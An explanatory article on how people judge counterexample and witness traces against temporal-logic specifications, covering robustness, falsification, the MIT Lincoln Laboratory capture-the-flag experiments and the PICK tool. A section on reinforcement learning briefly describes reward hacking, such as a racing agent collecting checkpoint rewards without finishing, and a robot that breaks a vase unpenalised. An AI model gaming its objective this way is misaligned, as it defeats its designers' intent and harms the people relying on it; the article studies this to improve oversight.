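# How people review counterexample and witness traces for unintended agent behavior

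## What a reviewer of traces has to decide

A trace is the recorded sequence of states, or of actions and observations, from one run of a system. A drone's flight log is a trace, and so is the transcript of an AI agent that browses the web or writes code. Engineers can use a search program to run a simulated system thousands of times and keep the runs that break a rule or score best on it. A person then has to read some of these traces and decide which show unintended behavior. The reviewer cannot rely on the rule alone, because it seldom covers everything that matters. A run may break the rule harmlessly, or obey it and still do damage. Research on how people make these judgments, and on how much they miss, comes from formal verification, robotics, human-factors studies and AI safety.

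The rule is the *specification*, a formal statement of which traces the system may produce. The *intent* is what the people responsible want from the system, including what the specification leaves out. Verification checks a system against its specification, and computers can do much of it. Validation checks that the specification, or the system, matches the intent. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), which studies whether people can validate rules written in signal temporal logic, calls validation inherently human-centered. It also cites the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements rather than to errors in implementing them.

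### Specifications in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (⇒). Most specifications rely mainly on three of them. The first two examples below come from Merz's tutorial *Model Checking*, which uses two programs competing for one resource.

| In words | In symbols | A trace satisfies it when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
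| always φ | G φ | φ holds at every step | G ¬(owns1 ∧ owns2): the two programs never own the resource at once |
| eventually φ | F φ | φ holds at some step | G (req1 ⇒ F owns1): whenever program 1 asks for the resource, it gets it sooner or later |
| φ until ψ | φ U ψ | ψ holds at some step, and φ at every step before it | still U open: the robot stands still until the door opens |

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same operators, with time windows added, to measured quantities. For example, G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120) means the speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds.

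A specification of this kind only sorts traces into two sets. *Counterexample Classification* (Vick, Kang and Tripakis, 2021) defines a property as a set of traces and a *counterexample* as any trace the system can produce that is outside that set. A *witness trace* is inside the set and shows a reader what the specification allows. An *unwanted trace* violates the intent behind the specification, and it can be inside or outside the set.

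### How a search finds traces

Searching blindly for counterexamples is slow, so most tools first turn the yes-or-no question into a number. *Robustness* states by how much a trace satisfies a specification (positive) or violates it (negative). For the condition speed ≤ 120, the robustness at any moment is 120 minus the speed. The operators combine such margins by fixed rules:

- "not" flips the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of the two values;
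- "always" takes the lowest value in the time window;
- "eventually" takes the highest value in the window;
- "φ until ψ" pairs ψ's value at each moment in the window with φ's lowest value up to that moment, keeps the smaller of the two, and then takes the best result over all moments.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) applies these rules to a simulated car with an automatic transmission and the speed limit above. When the driver floors the throttle at first and then releases it, the speed peaks just under 120 within the window and the robustness is +0.42. With full throttle throughout, the robustness is −0.21, and the trace is a counterexample. The first run also passes 120, but shortly after the 20 seconds end, so it satisfies the formula even though the behavior may not be wanted.

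*Falsification* is the automated search for inputs that make a system violate its specification. A falsifier proposes an input, simulates the run, computes the robustness, and uses the result to choose the next input, aiming to bring the robustness below zero. The nested minima and maxima make the robustness jagged as a function of the input, so falsifiers mostly use trial-and-error optimizers that need no derivatives. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model as the optimizer, and it needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools on 14 of 21 benchmark specifications. Falsification can also produce witness traces. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) points out that falsifying "not ψ" yields an input that satisfies ψ.

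Reinforcement learning can instead be used to increase robustness. A learning agent tries out actions and keeps those that earn the most reward, and the reward can be the robustness itself, as in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017). That paper also warns that a good learner will exploit any flaw in the reward that helps it score. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) recounts a well-known case in which designers rewarded an agent for progress in a race, and it collected checkpoint rewards without finishing. Scoring well on the measured objective in a way its designers did not intend is called *reward hacking*. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) predicts more of it as systems improve, because hand-written specifications are usually incomplete and more capable systems are better at finding the gaps.

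### A robot, a dock and a vase

Take a robot that must come within 0.5 m of a charging dock by step 10 and always stay at least 1 m from a person. In symbols:

F[0,10] (distance to dock ≤ 0.5) ∧ G (distance to person ≥ 1)

In trace A the robot gets within 0.2 m of the dock, a margin of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. At one point it passes 0.9 m from the person, a margin of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The robustness of an "and" is the smaller of the two margins, here min(0.3, −0.1) = −0.1. This is negative, so trace A is a counterexample.

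In trace B the robot again gets within 0.2 m of the dock and stays at least 1.4 m from the person. The trace's robustness is min(0.3, 0.4) = 0.3. On the way, the robot knocks over a vase, which is not in the specification.

A falsifier would report trace A and discard trace B. A learning agent would prefer B to A. It would also prefer B to a careful run that goes around the vase and stops 0.3 m from the dock, because that run scores only 0.2. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) also uses a vase, which stands in the path of an agent that earns reward only for moving a box. The paper argues that adding a penalty for broken vases does not solve the problem, because the agent could do many other kinds of damage, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls.

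### The possible verdicts

A reviewer of trace A has to consider three possible causes. The robot may have lost track of the person, which is a real fault. The specification may be too strict, for example if the person was standing behind a glass partition or had stepped toward the robot to hand it something. Or the simulator may be wrong, and no physical robot would have moved that way. *Model-Based Verification* (Lewis, Comella-Dorda and colleagues, 2001) gives the same three causes in its guidelines for engineers who use model checkers, which are programs that explore every state of a simplified model. It adds that several causes can be present at once.

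They advise checking the specification first, for instance by testing weaker versions of it, then examining the model, and only then taking the trace to engineers and domain experts as a possible defect. In one of their examples, a traffic light is reduced to two states, "red" and "go", with a loop from "go" back to itself. The model checker finds a run in which the light never returns to red, but the simplification created that run and the original light doesn't have it. Groce and Visser, in *What Went Wrong*, warn that even with a detailed trace, it can be quite difficult to tell a fault from a modeling assumption or an incorrect specification.

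Simulator errors are the easiest of the three to test for automatically. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, search for counterexamples on a fast learned model of the system, then rerun each one on the system itself and discard the spurious ones. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a driving failure as valid only if it recurs in three different simulators, which works as long as the three do not share a mistake. A crude simulator can also miss a genuine failure, which *SimFusion* (2026) treats as more serious than reporting a false one, because a false one only wastes effort.

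In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,160 simulated flights of a search-and-rescue drone system, varying the operator's commands, their timing and the conditions. Seventy-seven runs failed, and the team's software condensed them into 11 distinct cases. A researcher and the system's lead architect reviewed the cases and the flight logs in two meetings. Three cases turned out to be mistakes in the pass-fail rules, which did not allow for the autopilot treating two flight modes as one. The other eight looked genuine, although one exposed a missing requirement for what the drone should do if the operator orders it home during takeoff.

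The team then flew six of the eight on real drones. Four recurred, and one of those nearly caused a crash. The other two did not recur, apparently because the simulator modeled geofences (virtual boundaries) poorly. Before the flights, an expert who reviewed the logs had judged both to be real failures.

For a witness trace such as B, the choice is narrower. Either the behavior is intended or the specification is too loose. Papers often use "sound" and "complete" for these properties, but they define the terms differently. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, call a specification sound if everything it admits is intended. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses "complete" for roughly that and "sound" for a specification that rejects nothing valid. Looseness is easy to overlook when reading a specification. Lahiri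 describes one for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It requires every element of the result to appear in both lists and none to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong", but an empty result satisfies it whatever the lists contain. A single witness trace with an empty result would have shown the gap.

### Why the specification cannot settle it

A program can calculate whether trace B satisfies the specification, but it cannot determine from the specification and the trace alone whether trace B is acceptable. Suppose two households install the same robot with the same specification. In one home the vase is an heirloom, and in the other it is a plastic pot that the owner is happy to see pushed aside. The program receives identical inputs in both homes and must return the same verdict, so it is wrong in one of them. Dai and colleagues make the general point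 that no automatic check can establish a match with intent, because only the user knows the intent. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) calls this a property of the problem and not a design choice.

The argument applies to programs that have no other information. A program with more information, such as a written description, can do better. Dai and colleagues have a language model translate the description into two deliberately dissimilar formal languages, and accept the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. On two coding benchmarks, the accepted specifications that admitted every correct reference output rejected 98.6% and 96.2% of buggy programs. The equivalence check catches translation errors, but if the owner's description doesn't mention vases, two faithful translations will both omit them. A language model could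 still guess that most people dislike broken vases, and it would usually be right, but where owners differ, somebody has to ask the owner.

### Judging a trace and judging a specification

A reviewer has to decide whether a particular run is acceptable and whether the specification is good enough. The second decision concerns every trace the specification allows, including those that nobody has generated. One unwanted trace that satisfies the specification proves it too loose, but reviewing acceptable traces, however many, doesn't settle whether it is good enough.

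Hurley and colleagues built this asymmetry into an experiment in which people judged whether a specification guaranteed that a robot would win a simple game. Two of their three groups had to supply traces to back their answers. A single losing trace that obeyed the specification was enough for "invalid". For "valid" the researchers asked for three winning traces, which they acknowledge is no exhaustive search. (Overall accuracy was 65%, where guessing would give 50%.)

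A reviewer cannot read every allowed trace because there are too many. A robot that can move in four directions or stay put has 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible action sequences over ten steps. Vick and colleagues' four-state model of an eavesdropper has infinitely many counterexamples because some of its steps can repeat forever. Random sampling helps a little. If 1% of the allowed traces are unwanted, a reviewer who reads 100 random ones has a 37% chance of seeing none of the unwanted traces, and would have to read about 300 to lower that chance to 5%.

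Choosing traces deliberately should work better than choosing them at random. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people a varied set of traces that only just satisfy the specification. Because these traces lie close to the specification's thresholds, they would expose a badly chosen threshold for distance to the person. They don't particularly help with the vase, since breaking it doesn't change trace B's robustness.

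### Counting what reviewers see and catch

Four quantities describe how well a review works, and an example with invented counts illustrates them. Suppose a search records 1,000 traces, 50 of them unwanted, and a filter passes 200 traces to a reviewer, who flags 46. Fifty unwanted traces in 1,000 is a plausible order of magnitude. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) cites a driving-test tool that exposed an average of 50 failures per 1,000 simulations, though the rate in the drone project was below 1%.

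| | Unwanted | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded by the search | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Read by the reviewer | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Flagged by the reviewer | 30 | 16 | 46 |

- *Coverage* is the share of all unwanted traces that reach a human reviewer: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- *Catch rate* is the share of the unwanted traces a reviewer reads that the reviewer flags: 30 of 40, or 75%.
- *False alarm rate* is the share of acceptable traces that the reviewer wrongly flags: 16 of the 160 read, or 10%.
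- *Prevalence* is the share of unwanted traces among those under review: 40 of 200, or 20%.

The share of unwanted traces that the process finds is its coverage multiplied by the reviewer's catch rate. Here it finds 30 of the 50, or 60%, and a more careful reviewer could not raise that above 80%, the share covered. Flags are more likely to be right when unwanted traces make up more of what the reviewer reads. Here about two flags in three are right. If the same person read all 1,000 traces with the same catch and false alarm rates, prevalence would fall to 5%. There would be about 95 false alarms and 37 or 38 real catches, so fewer than three flags in ten would be right. That estimate is optimistic because people tend to miss more of what they rarely see.

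Coverage is the hardest of the four to measure. A pipeline that forwards only counterexamples has zero coverage of traces like B, however attentive its reviewers are. The table gives the total number of unwanted traces as 50, but in a real project that total is unknown. Over 18 months, the drone system's developers found one of the eight faults that looked genuine in the simulated flights, and no one knows how many faults both the developers and the search missed.

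## The capture-the-flag experiments: judging a specification with and without example traces

Engineers often describe temporal logic as readable by people, since every symbol in a formula stands for something definite, such as a position or a time limit. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked for evidence of this. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three cited social-science research in support, and none had tested whether anyone besides its authors could interpret its specifications.

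The three researchers, all at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, then ran such a test. In 2024, Hurley and colleagues at the same laboratory, including Siu, ran a second experiment in which some participants had to build example traces before giving a verdict.

### Thirty verdicts each

The first experiment used a simplified game of capture the flag on a grid. A blue team must reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who in this version never move. Participants saw a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic that limited where blue could go and when. They had to decide whether blue would win under every plan the specification allows, and could choose one of three answers:

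- valid;
- invalid, because no plan can satisfy the specification;
- invalid, because some plan satisfies the specification and still loses.

A losing plan that satisfies the specification is an unwanted trace of the same kind as the robot's run past the broken vase.

The 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and from formal-methods research groups. After a tutorial with practice questions, each judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60 and rated their confidence in every answer. They earned $5 plus 67 cents per correct answer, with a bonus for the best score. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols. Siu told MIT News (2023) that they were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

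Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. On average they got 13.6 of 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The format made no detectable difference, although participants said they preferred the text. Unfamiliar symbols cannot be the only difficulty, since the text version had none. The length and nesting of the specifications also had no detectable effect within the narrow range the researchers tried.

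Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. The average participant scored lower than that, though somewhat higher than the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers.

### The bias toward approval

Accuracy depended heavily on whether the specification was valid. Participants were right more often than wrong on valid specifications (effect size *d* = 0.82), but wrong more often than right on specifications that allowed a loss (*d* = −1.12). This measure expresses a difference in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. Siu and colleagues call this pattern an affirmation bias. It is a problem for validation because a reviewer's main job is to catch specifications that allow a loss.

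Part of the second result comes from the design, because people who guess at random among three answers are also wrong more often than right. But random guessing doesn't explain why the same people were mostly right about valid specifications. A tendency to answer "valid" explains both results.

Siu and colleagues found a weaker form of the same bias in data from Greenman and colleagues, who had asked students and researchers trained in linear temporal logic whether a trace satisfied a formula. That task is closer to reviewing traces, and the participants, who had training and only two answers to choose from, did better at it. Correct answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every comparison except for one group of students judging traces that did not satisfy the formula. Siu and colleagues also cite older experiments with the specification language Z that found similar biases.

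They offer several possible explanations. People take longer to process negative information and tend to avoid the effort, and they tend to favor the status quo. The explanation most relevant to traces is *satisficing*, or settling for the first option that seems good enough. Participants may have looked for one winning plan, found it, and answered "valid" without considering the other plans.

A small invented example, using rules close to those of the second experiment, shows how this goes wrong. Take a grid with squares numbered 0 to 6 in each direction, on which blue moves one square at a time, horizontally or vertically. Blue starts at (0, 0) and has 30 steps to reach (6, 6). A red player stands at (3, 3), and blue loses if it enters that square or any of the eight around it. The specification is:

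F[0,30] (x = 6 ∧ y = 6) ∧ G[0,30] ¬(x = 3 ∧ y = 3)

The specification requires blue to reach the target in time and never enter red's own square. A route along the bottom edge and up the right-hand side satisfies this and wins. Someone who sketches that route and stops will answer "valid". But the specification also allows a route through (2, 3), right beside the red player, and that route loses. Of the 524 shortest routes that satisfy the specification, 450 lose. People planning a route naturally look for a good one, so they can infer little about the other routes from finding a winning one first.

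### Experts were confident either way

Participants rated their familiarity with formal methods on a five-point scale. Some had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic, so the researchers lowered a rating when the participant's written explanation did not support it. That left 13 participants with a rating of 4 or 5.

Familiarity correlated weakly with higher scores (rank correlation 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation in participants' ranking. It was more strongly related to confidence. The 13 familiar participants reported very high confidence, which did not differ significantly between their right and wrong answers. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful (*d* = 0.12). Asking an expert how sure they were would therefore not help a project manager decide which of the expert's approvals to double-check.

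In fairness to the experts, Siu and colleagues add that people who work on formal methods seldom check specifications by hand and more often use them to learn or prove properties of a system. The group of thirteen people was also small.

The second experiment had even fewer experts (only seven participants rated themselves above 3), and familiarity had no significant effect on accuracy. Confidence again did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones in any condition. Participants with more experience in science and engineering were more confident overall, and the correlation was stronger on questions they got wrong (0.53) than on questions they got right (0.32).

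### Building traces before answering

Hurley and colleagues wanted to know whether people would judge a specification better if they first had to explore what it allows. The idea comes from education research on active learning, in which students do something with the material instead of only reading or hearing it. A review of 225 studies of science and engineering courses had found that active learning raises performance and lowers failure rates.

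The researchers built a new game, in which blue wins by reaching a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary red player. They recruited 55 adults, mostly from the same volunteer pool, and gave each of them ten specifications to judge as valid or invalid. Participants fell into three conditions:

- The control group gave only a verdict, with scratch paper available.
- A second group also had to supply traces that satisfied the specification: three winning ones for "valid" or one losing one for "invalid". Nobody checked the traces during the session.
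- A third group had the same task, but software checked each trace against the specification and rejected any that broke it.

Four members of the second group thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers excluded their scores from the analysis. The other 51 divided as follows. The times and accuracy figures exclude participants who gave up.

| Condition | Participants | Gave up | Mean time (minutes) | Mean accuracy |
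|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 17 | 4 | 20 | 62% |
| Traces, unchecked | 18 | 3 | 36 | 66% |
| Traces, checked by software | 16 | 1 | 40 | 67% |

All three groups beat random guessing, and the differences in accuracy between them were not statistically significant. Building traces roughly doubled the time people spent. Hurley and colleagues consider accuracy of 60% to 70% unacceptable for most practical uses.

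The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit, however. With 13 to 15 people left in each group and standard deviations of 13 to 16 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the checked and control groups is roughly −6 to +16 points. The exclusions may also have favored the control group. The researchers decided after the fact who had given up, using different criteria for each condition. In the control group, they excluded people who averaged less than a minute per question, which removed four of 17. In the checked group, they removed one of 16. If the people who rushed were also the least accurate, removing them raised the control group's average the most.

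Automatic checking did seem to make the task more bearable. Fourteen participants wrote afterwards that the task was confusing or frustrating. Eight of them had built traces without the checker, five were in the control group, and only one had used the checker.

### Why 45% and 65% are not comparable

Part of the 20-point difference between the two experiments probably comes from the number of possible answers rather than from people improving.

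| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Expected score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Specifications per participant | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols per specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Participants who gave up | not removed | removed |
| Mean accuracy | 45% | 65% |

In 2023, a participant who saw that a specification was invalid but gave the wrong reason got no credit. That could not happen in 2024, when every specification had at least one trace that satisfied it and "invalid" was a single answer.

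A rough correction for guessing assumes that people know some of the answers and guess evenly among the choices on the rest. An accuracy of 45% with three choices then corresponds to knowing about 18% of the answers, and 65% with two choices to knowing 30%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 12. Even that estimate is unreliable, because people in the first experiment probably guessed "valid" more often than the other answers, and the game, the tutorial and the specifications all changed between the experiments.

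### Good traces behind wrong verdicts

The traces that participants built are more informative than their scores. Without automatic checking, 34% of the traces broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. Some overran a time limit by one step, some ignored part of the specification, and some were too short to mean anything. With checking, the software rejected 108 of 506 traces (21%), and participants could try again. After three failures in a row, they could give up and guess, which they did on eight of 160 questions. The researchers counted these guesses as wrong.

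Hurley and colleagues then compared the unchecked traces with the verdicts they supported. When the specification was valid, correct verdicts were more likely than wrong ones to come with traces that satisfied it. This is at least partly because no losing trace can satisfy a valid specification, so anyone who wrongly answered "invalid" and supplied a losing trace must have supplied one that violated the specification.

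When the specification was invalid, the pattern reversed, and wrong verdicts were more likely to come with traces that satisfied it. These participants had understood the rules well enough to construct plans that followed them, but had missed a plan that followed the rules and lost. This fits the satisficing explanation, and the task may have encouraged satisficing, since participants needed only three winning traces to answer "valid". Hurley and colleagues suggest that building traces may have drawn people's attention to one part of what the specification allows.

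The reversal also means that some people reached the right verdict for a bad reason. They answered "invalid" and supported it with a trace that violated the specification, which is not evidence against the specification. A score based only on verdicts counts these answers as correct.

One participant described a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get tagged. If the robot could not get tagged, the participant checked whether it could still fail to reach the target in 30 steps. This amounts to falsification by hand, in which the participant looks for behavior that violates the intent.

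The second experiment did not reproduce the approval bias in its accuracy figures, however. Accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. The smaller sample may have hidden an effect, or the bias may have depended on the three-answer format or the particular specifications. The evidence for the bias therefore comes mainly from the first experiment, the reanalyzed data and the older work on Z.

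### How far the results carry over

Siu and colleagues caution against using their figures to predict how well people would validate real robots. Most participants in both experiments were new to formal methods, and all were new to the task. The experts' results suggest that training in logic would not help much, but other kinds of experience might. Both teams mention professions that look for broken rules or loopholes, such as auditors, lawyers and compliance officers, but neither tested them. People working in a domain they know, such as a warehouse manager in a warehouse, might also do better than people new to an invented game.

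Each participant also attended only one session. Much of the research that finds strong benefits from active learning follows students for a semester or longer, so building traces might still help with more practice.

The game was easier than reality in that the specifications were short and the red players stood still. But Hurley and colleagues also made it harder by deliberately writing every specification in absolute grid positions, because a rule such as "always stay more than two squares from red" would have made the task trivial. Engineers can often write rules in that more natural form, as in the earlier example of a robot that must stay at least 1 m from a person, so some of the difficulty came from how the researchers chose to write the rules.

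The intent, "blue wins", was also unusually simple, because the researchers needed an exact definition of what people wanted in order to score the answers. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that a computer could have checked it too. They argue that if people struggle with so simple an intent, they will probably do worse with one like "watch out for nearby cyclists". That is plausible for the task they set, which was to foresee everything a specification allows, but less clear when people have a trace to look at. Most people would notice the vase breaking in a recording, even though few would think of it when reading the robot's specification.

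That difference limits what the experiments can show about trace review. Participants had to imagine the unwanted trace themselves. The results are evidence of how poorly people foresee such traces, but they don't measure what share people would catch if a tool showed them the traces.

### Letting a machine find the edge cases

Both teams proposed using a machine to produce some of the behavior that people would otherwise have to imagine. Siu and colleagues suggested showing example runs alongside the specification. Hurley and colleagues went further by suggesting that software search for edge cases to show people, in the form of traces that only just satisfy the specification.

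In the grid example, the robustness of the whole specification would not help, because all 524 routes score 0. The first clause requires exact coordinates, a trace can meet an exact equality only with a margin of zero, and an "and" takes the smallest margin. The second clause, taken alone, does separate the routes. Its margin is the closest that blue comes to the red player, counted in squares with diagonal steps allowed, which is 1 on each of the 450 losing routes and at least 2 on each of the 74 winning ones. A tool that ranked routes by this clause would show the reviewer losing routes first. It could do so only because the specification mentions the red player's position, whereas the robot's specification did not mention the vase.

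*SPECOLA* (2026), which describes a tool for evaluating robots against specifications, applies a similar idea to robot test runs. In one task, a robot arm must put a chocolate pudding in a basket, and a hand-set threshold determines whether it succeeded. One run passed by 0.056 mm and another failed by 14.9 mm, although the pudding ended up just inside the basket in both. A run that placed it well inside passed by 57.9 mm. Low margins thus identified two runs whose labels a person might well dispute, but this was a demonstration by the tool's developers, not an experiment with reviewers.

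No experiment appears to have tested the 2024 proposal directly, by asking people to approve or reject a specification with and without machine-chosen edge cases. The nearest earlier evidence is from *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, in which Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022) asked people to work out hidden rules from diagrams, such as the rules of a dinner party among fictional blobs. Showing several rule-abiding examples at once made no clear difference. Adding examples that broke the rules helped somewhat on each of the three sets of rules tested. Participants who thought aloud used these examples to guess which rule was being broken, then checked the guess against the rule-abiding ones. This often failed on a larger problem because there were too many possible rules, though carefully matched pairs of rule-abiding and rule-breaking examples helped.

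Those examples broke the rules, whereas the edge cases Hurley and colleagues have in mind satisfy the rules but violate the intent. The closest later work is *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026). Its participants also classified traces that a tool had chosen, but they did so to pick among several candidate specifications rather than to approve one.

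## Choosing between specifications by accepting and rejecting traces

People lean toward approving a specification when they judge it alone, so Siu and colleagues suggested showing them several and asking which one is right. PICK (Pairwise Iterative-Choice Knockout), a tool that Prasad and colleagues developed at Brown University, also helps people choose among several specifications, but its users don't have to read them. They accept or reject example traces, and the tool uses their answers to rule out specifications.

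Prasad and colleagues designed PICK for people who use a language model to turn an English description into a formula. The description may be ambiguous, the model may translate it incorrectly, and the user may not know the notation well enough to notice.

### How the votes work

1. The user describes the wanted behavior, and a language model writes several candidate formulas. About four is a good default, according to Prasad and colleagues.
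2. PICK groups candidates that mean the same thing and looks for traces on which the rest disagree. It shows two traces at a time, because people notice differences more easily side by side.
3. The user accepts or rejects each trace, or marks it "unsure", which has no effect on the votes.
4. PICK checks each trace against every candidate. Accepting a trace gives an upvote to the candidates that allow it and a downvote to those that forbid it. Rejecting a trace gives a downvote to the candidates that allow it and nothing to the others.
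5. PICK removes a candidate after two downvotes. It stops when only one candidate remains and has at least one upvote, or when none remains.

Rejecting a trace deliberately gives no upvotes to any candidate. If it did, a candidate could win merely because the user disliked everything else.

### Two candidates for the dock robot

Suppose the language model offers two candidates for the robot that has to reach its charging dock:

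- Candidate A, "eventually reach the dock": F dock
- Candidate B, "eventually reach the dock and never break anything": F dock ∧ G ¬broken

Every trace that B allows, A allows as well. The traces that separate them satisfy A and violate B:

F dock ∧ ¬(F dock ∧ G ¬broken) ≡ F dock ∧ F broken

In words, the robot reaches the dock and breaks something at some point in the run. A program can generate such a trace directly from the formula. No trace separates the candidates in the other direction, so PICK would pair this one with a trace that both allow. The four possible votes have these effects:

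| Trace | Vote | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot reaches the dock, nothing breaks | Accept | Upvote | Upvote |
| Robot reaches the dock, nothing breaks | Reject | Downvote | Downvote |
| Robot reaches the dock, vase breaks | Accept | Upvote | Downvote |
| Robot reaches the dock, vase breaks | Reject | Downvote | No vote |

An owner with an heirloom vase accepts the clean run and rejects the other. A now has one downvote and B has none, but both remain candidates. The next pair might be another clean run and one in which the robot breaks a lamp. If the owner again accepts the clean run and rejects the other, A gets its second downvote and B wins with two upvotes. An owner who doesn't mind breakages accepts all four traces, which eliminates B and leaves A.

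PICK would work less well for an owner who minds a broken lamp but not a broken vase. If the traces show which object broke, each breakage the owner accepts counts against B, and each one they reject counts against A. By the third breakage, PICK will have eliminated one candidate and settled on the other, even though neither formula describes what this owner wants.

PICK eliminates both candidates if the user keeps rejecting traces for behavior that both allow. Suppose another owner wants the robot to stay out of the nursery, but the robot crosses it in every run shown. This owner rejects both traces in the first pair, which removes A with two downvotes. B has only one downvote, but PICK cannot select it without an upvote, so PICK shows another run that B allows. The owner rejects that run too, leaving no candidates, which is the right outcome because neither formula mentions the nursery.

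Prasad and colleagues say that the user may also end up with no candidate because they misjudged a trace or don't have a consistent idea of what they want. PICK keeps all past votes on screen so that the user can change them, which can bring back a removed candidate. The user can also rewrite the description, and PICK then applies the earlier votes to the new candidates.

### How well people judge a single trace

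PICK relies on people judging single traces more accurately than they read or write formulas. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) compared these three skills in students and researchers. Participants said whether a trace satisfied a formula, described formulas in English, and wrote formulas from English sentences. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

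| Group | Matching a trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK students, 2023 | 1.9% | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| UK students, 2024 | 2.8% | 16.0% | 25.0% |
| Researchers at a symposium on temporal logic | 8.3% | 19.8% | 33.7% |
| US students, before a lecture on the logic | 27.2% | 48.4% | 66.1% |
| US students, after the lecture | 19.9% | 39.2% | 63.3% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so percentages can be compared only within a row. In every row, matching a trace was the easiest task and writing a formula was the hardest.

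*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier survey that collected 728 yes-or-no judgments from 97 students and researchers. Each trace had five states, the last of which repeated forever. Of the answers, 82 (11%) showed evidence of a specific misunderstanding. In nearly half of these, people misread "until" and thought a trace could satisfy "red until blue" even if blue never came on, as long as red stayed on forever.

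Siu and colleagues found a weaker form of the approval bias in this survey. If PICK users share that bias, they will accept traces they should reject. In the dock example, wrongly accepting a trace with a broken vase counts against B, the stricter candidate, so the bias would favor looser specifications.

These error rates are only a rough guide to how often PICK users misjudge traces. The surveys tested whether people understood the logic, while a PICK user compares a trace with a description or with what they want, and doesn't need to know what "until" means. But what a user wants can be vaguer than a formula.

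### Novices with PICK and trained people without it

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on temporal logic with 50 crowdworkers. The participants had programming experience and some familiarity with Boolean logic, but were not required to know temporal logic. Each worked on three descriptions of a panel of colored lights and saw traces but never the formulas. The candidate formulas had been written for the same descriptions by trained participants in the two surveys by Greenman and colleagues. Many were wrong, but each set included a correct one.

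| Description | Candidates | Traces judged (median, successful participants) | Clear advantage over trained people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first | 9 | 14 | Yes |
| Red is on for zero or more states, then goes off for good | 7 | 16 | No |
| Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | 3 | 8 | No |

The novices ended with the correct formula in 84 of 150 cases (56.0%). The trained people had written a correct formula in 104 of 240 cases (43.3%) in the 2023 survey and 59 of 134 (44.0%) in the 2024 survey.

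Only the first description showed a clear difference, perhaps because of a common mistake that is easy to overlook when writing a formula but easier to see in a trace. Many trained people wrote F(red ∧ X G ¬red), where X means "in the next state". The formula requires red to be on at some point and off in every later state, but it also allows red to be on earlier, for example in the first and third states. In the 2024 survey, 14 people made this mistake. Someone who sees that trace only has to notice that red is on twice.

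The comparison favors PICK because the trained people had to write a formula from scratch, the hardest of the three skills in the surveys, while the novices chose from candidates that included a correct one. A fairer test would have included novices choosing from the same candidates without PICK, but Prasad and colleagues did not want to teach novices to read the logic. The study does show that untrained people can often pick out a correct formula they may be unable to read, though they failed in 44% of cases.

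### Regular expressions and access rules

Two further studies did include such a comparison. In one, the candidates were regular expressions, which are patterns that describe allowed strings of text, and the "traces" were short strings. In the other, the candidates were access-control policies, which state who may do what with which files or machines, and the "traces" were access requests. In each study, one group of 50 chose directly from a list of candidates, a second used PICK with the list visible, and a third used PICK with the list hidden. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the first group.

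| Problem | List only | PICK, list visible | PICK, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of a's and b's | 22% | 60%* | 72%* |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84%* |
| Dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70%* | 66%* |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66%* | 70%* |
| Grading policy | 46% | 68%* | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

The PICK groups scored higher in all 14 comparisons, and eight of the differences were significant. Seeing the list made no significant difference to people who used PICK. Even among the 13 people in the list-only group who regularly used regular expressions, none solved both the first problem and the dates problem.

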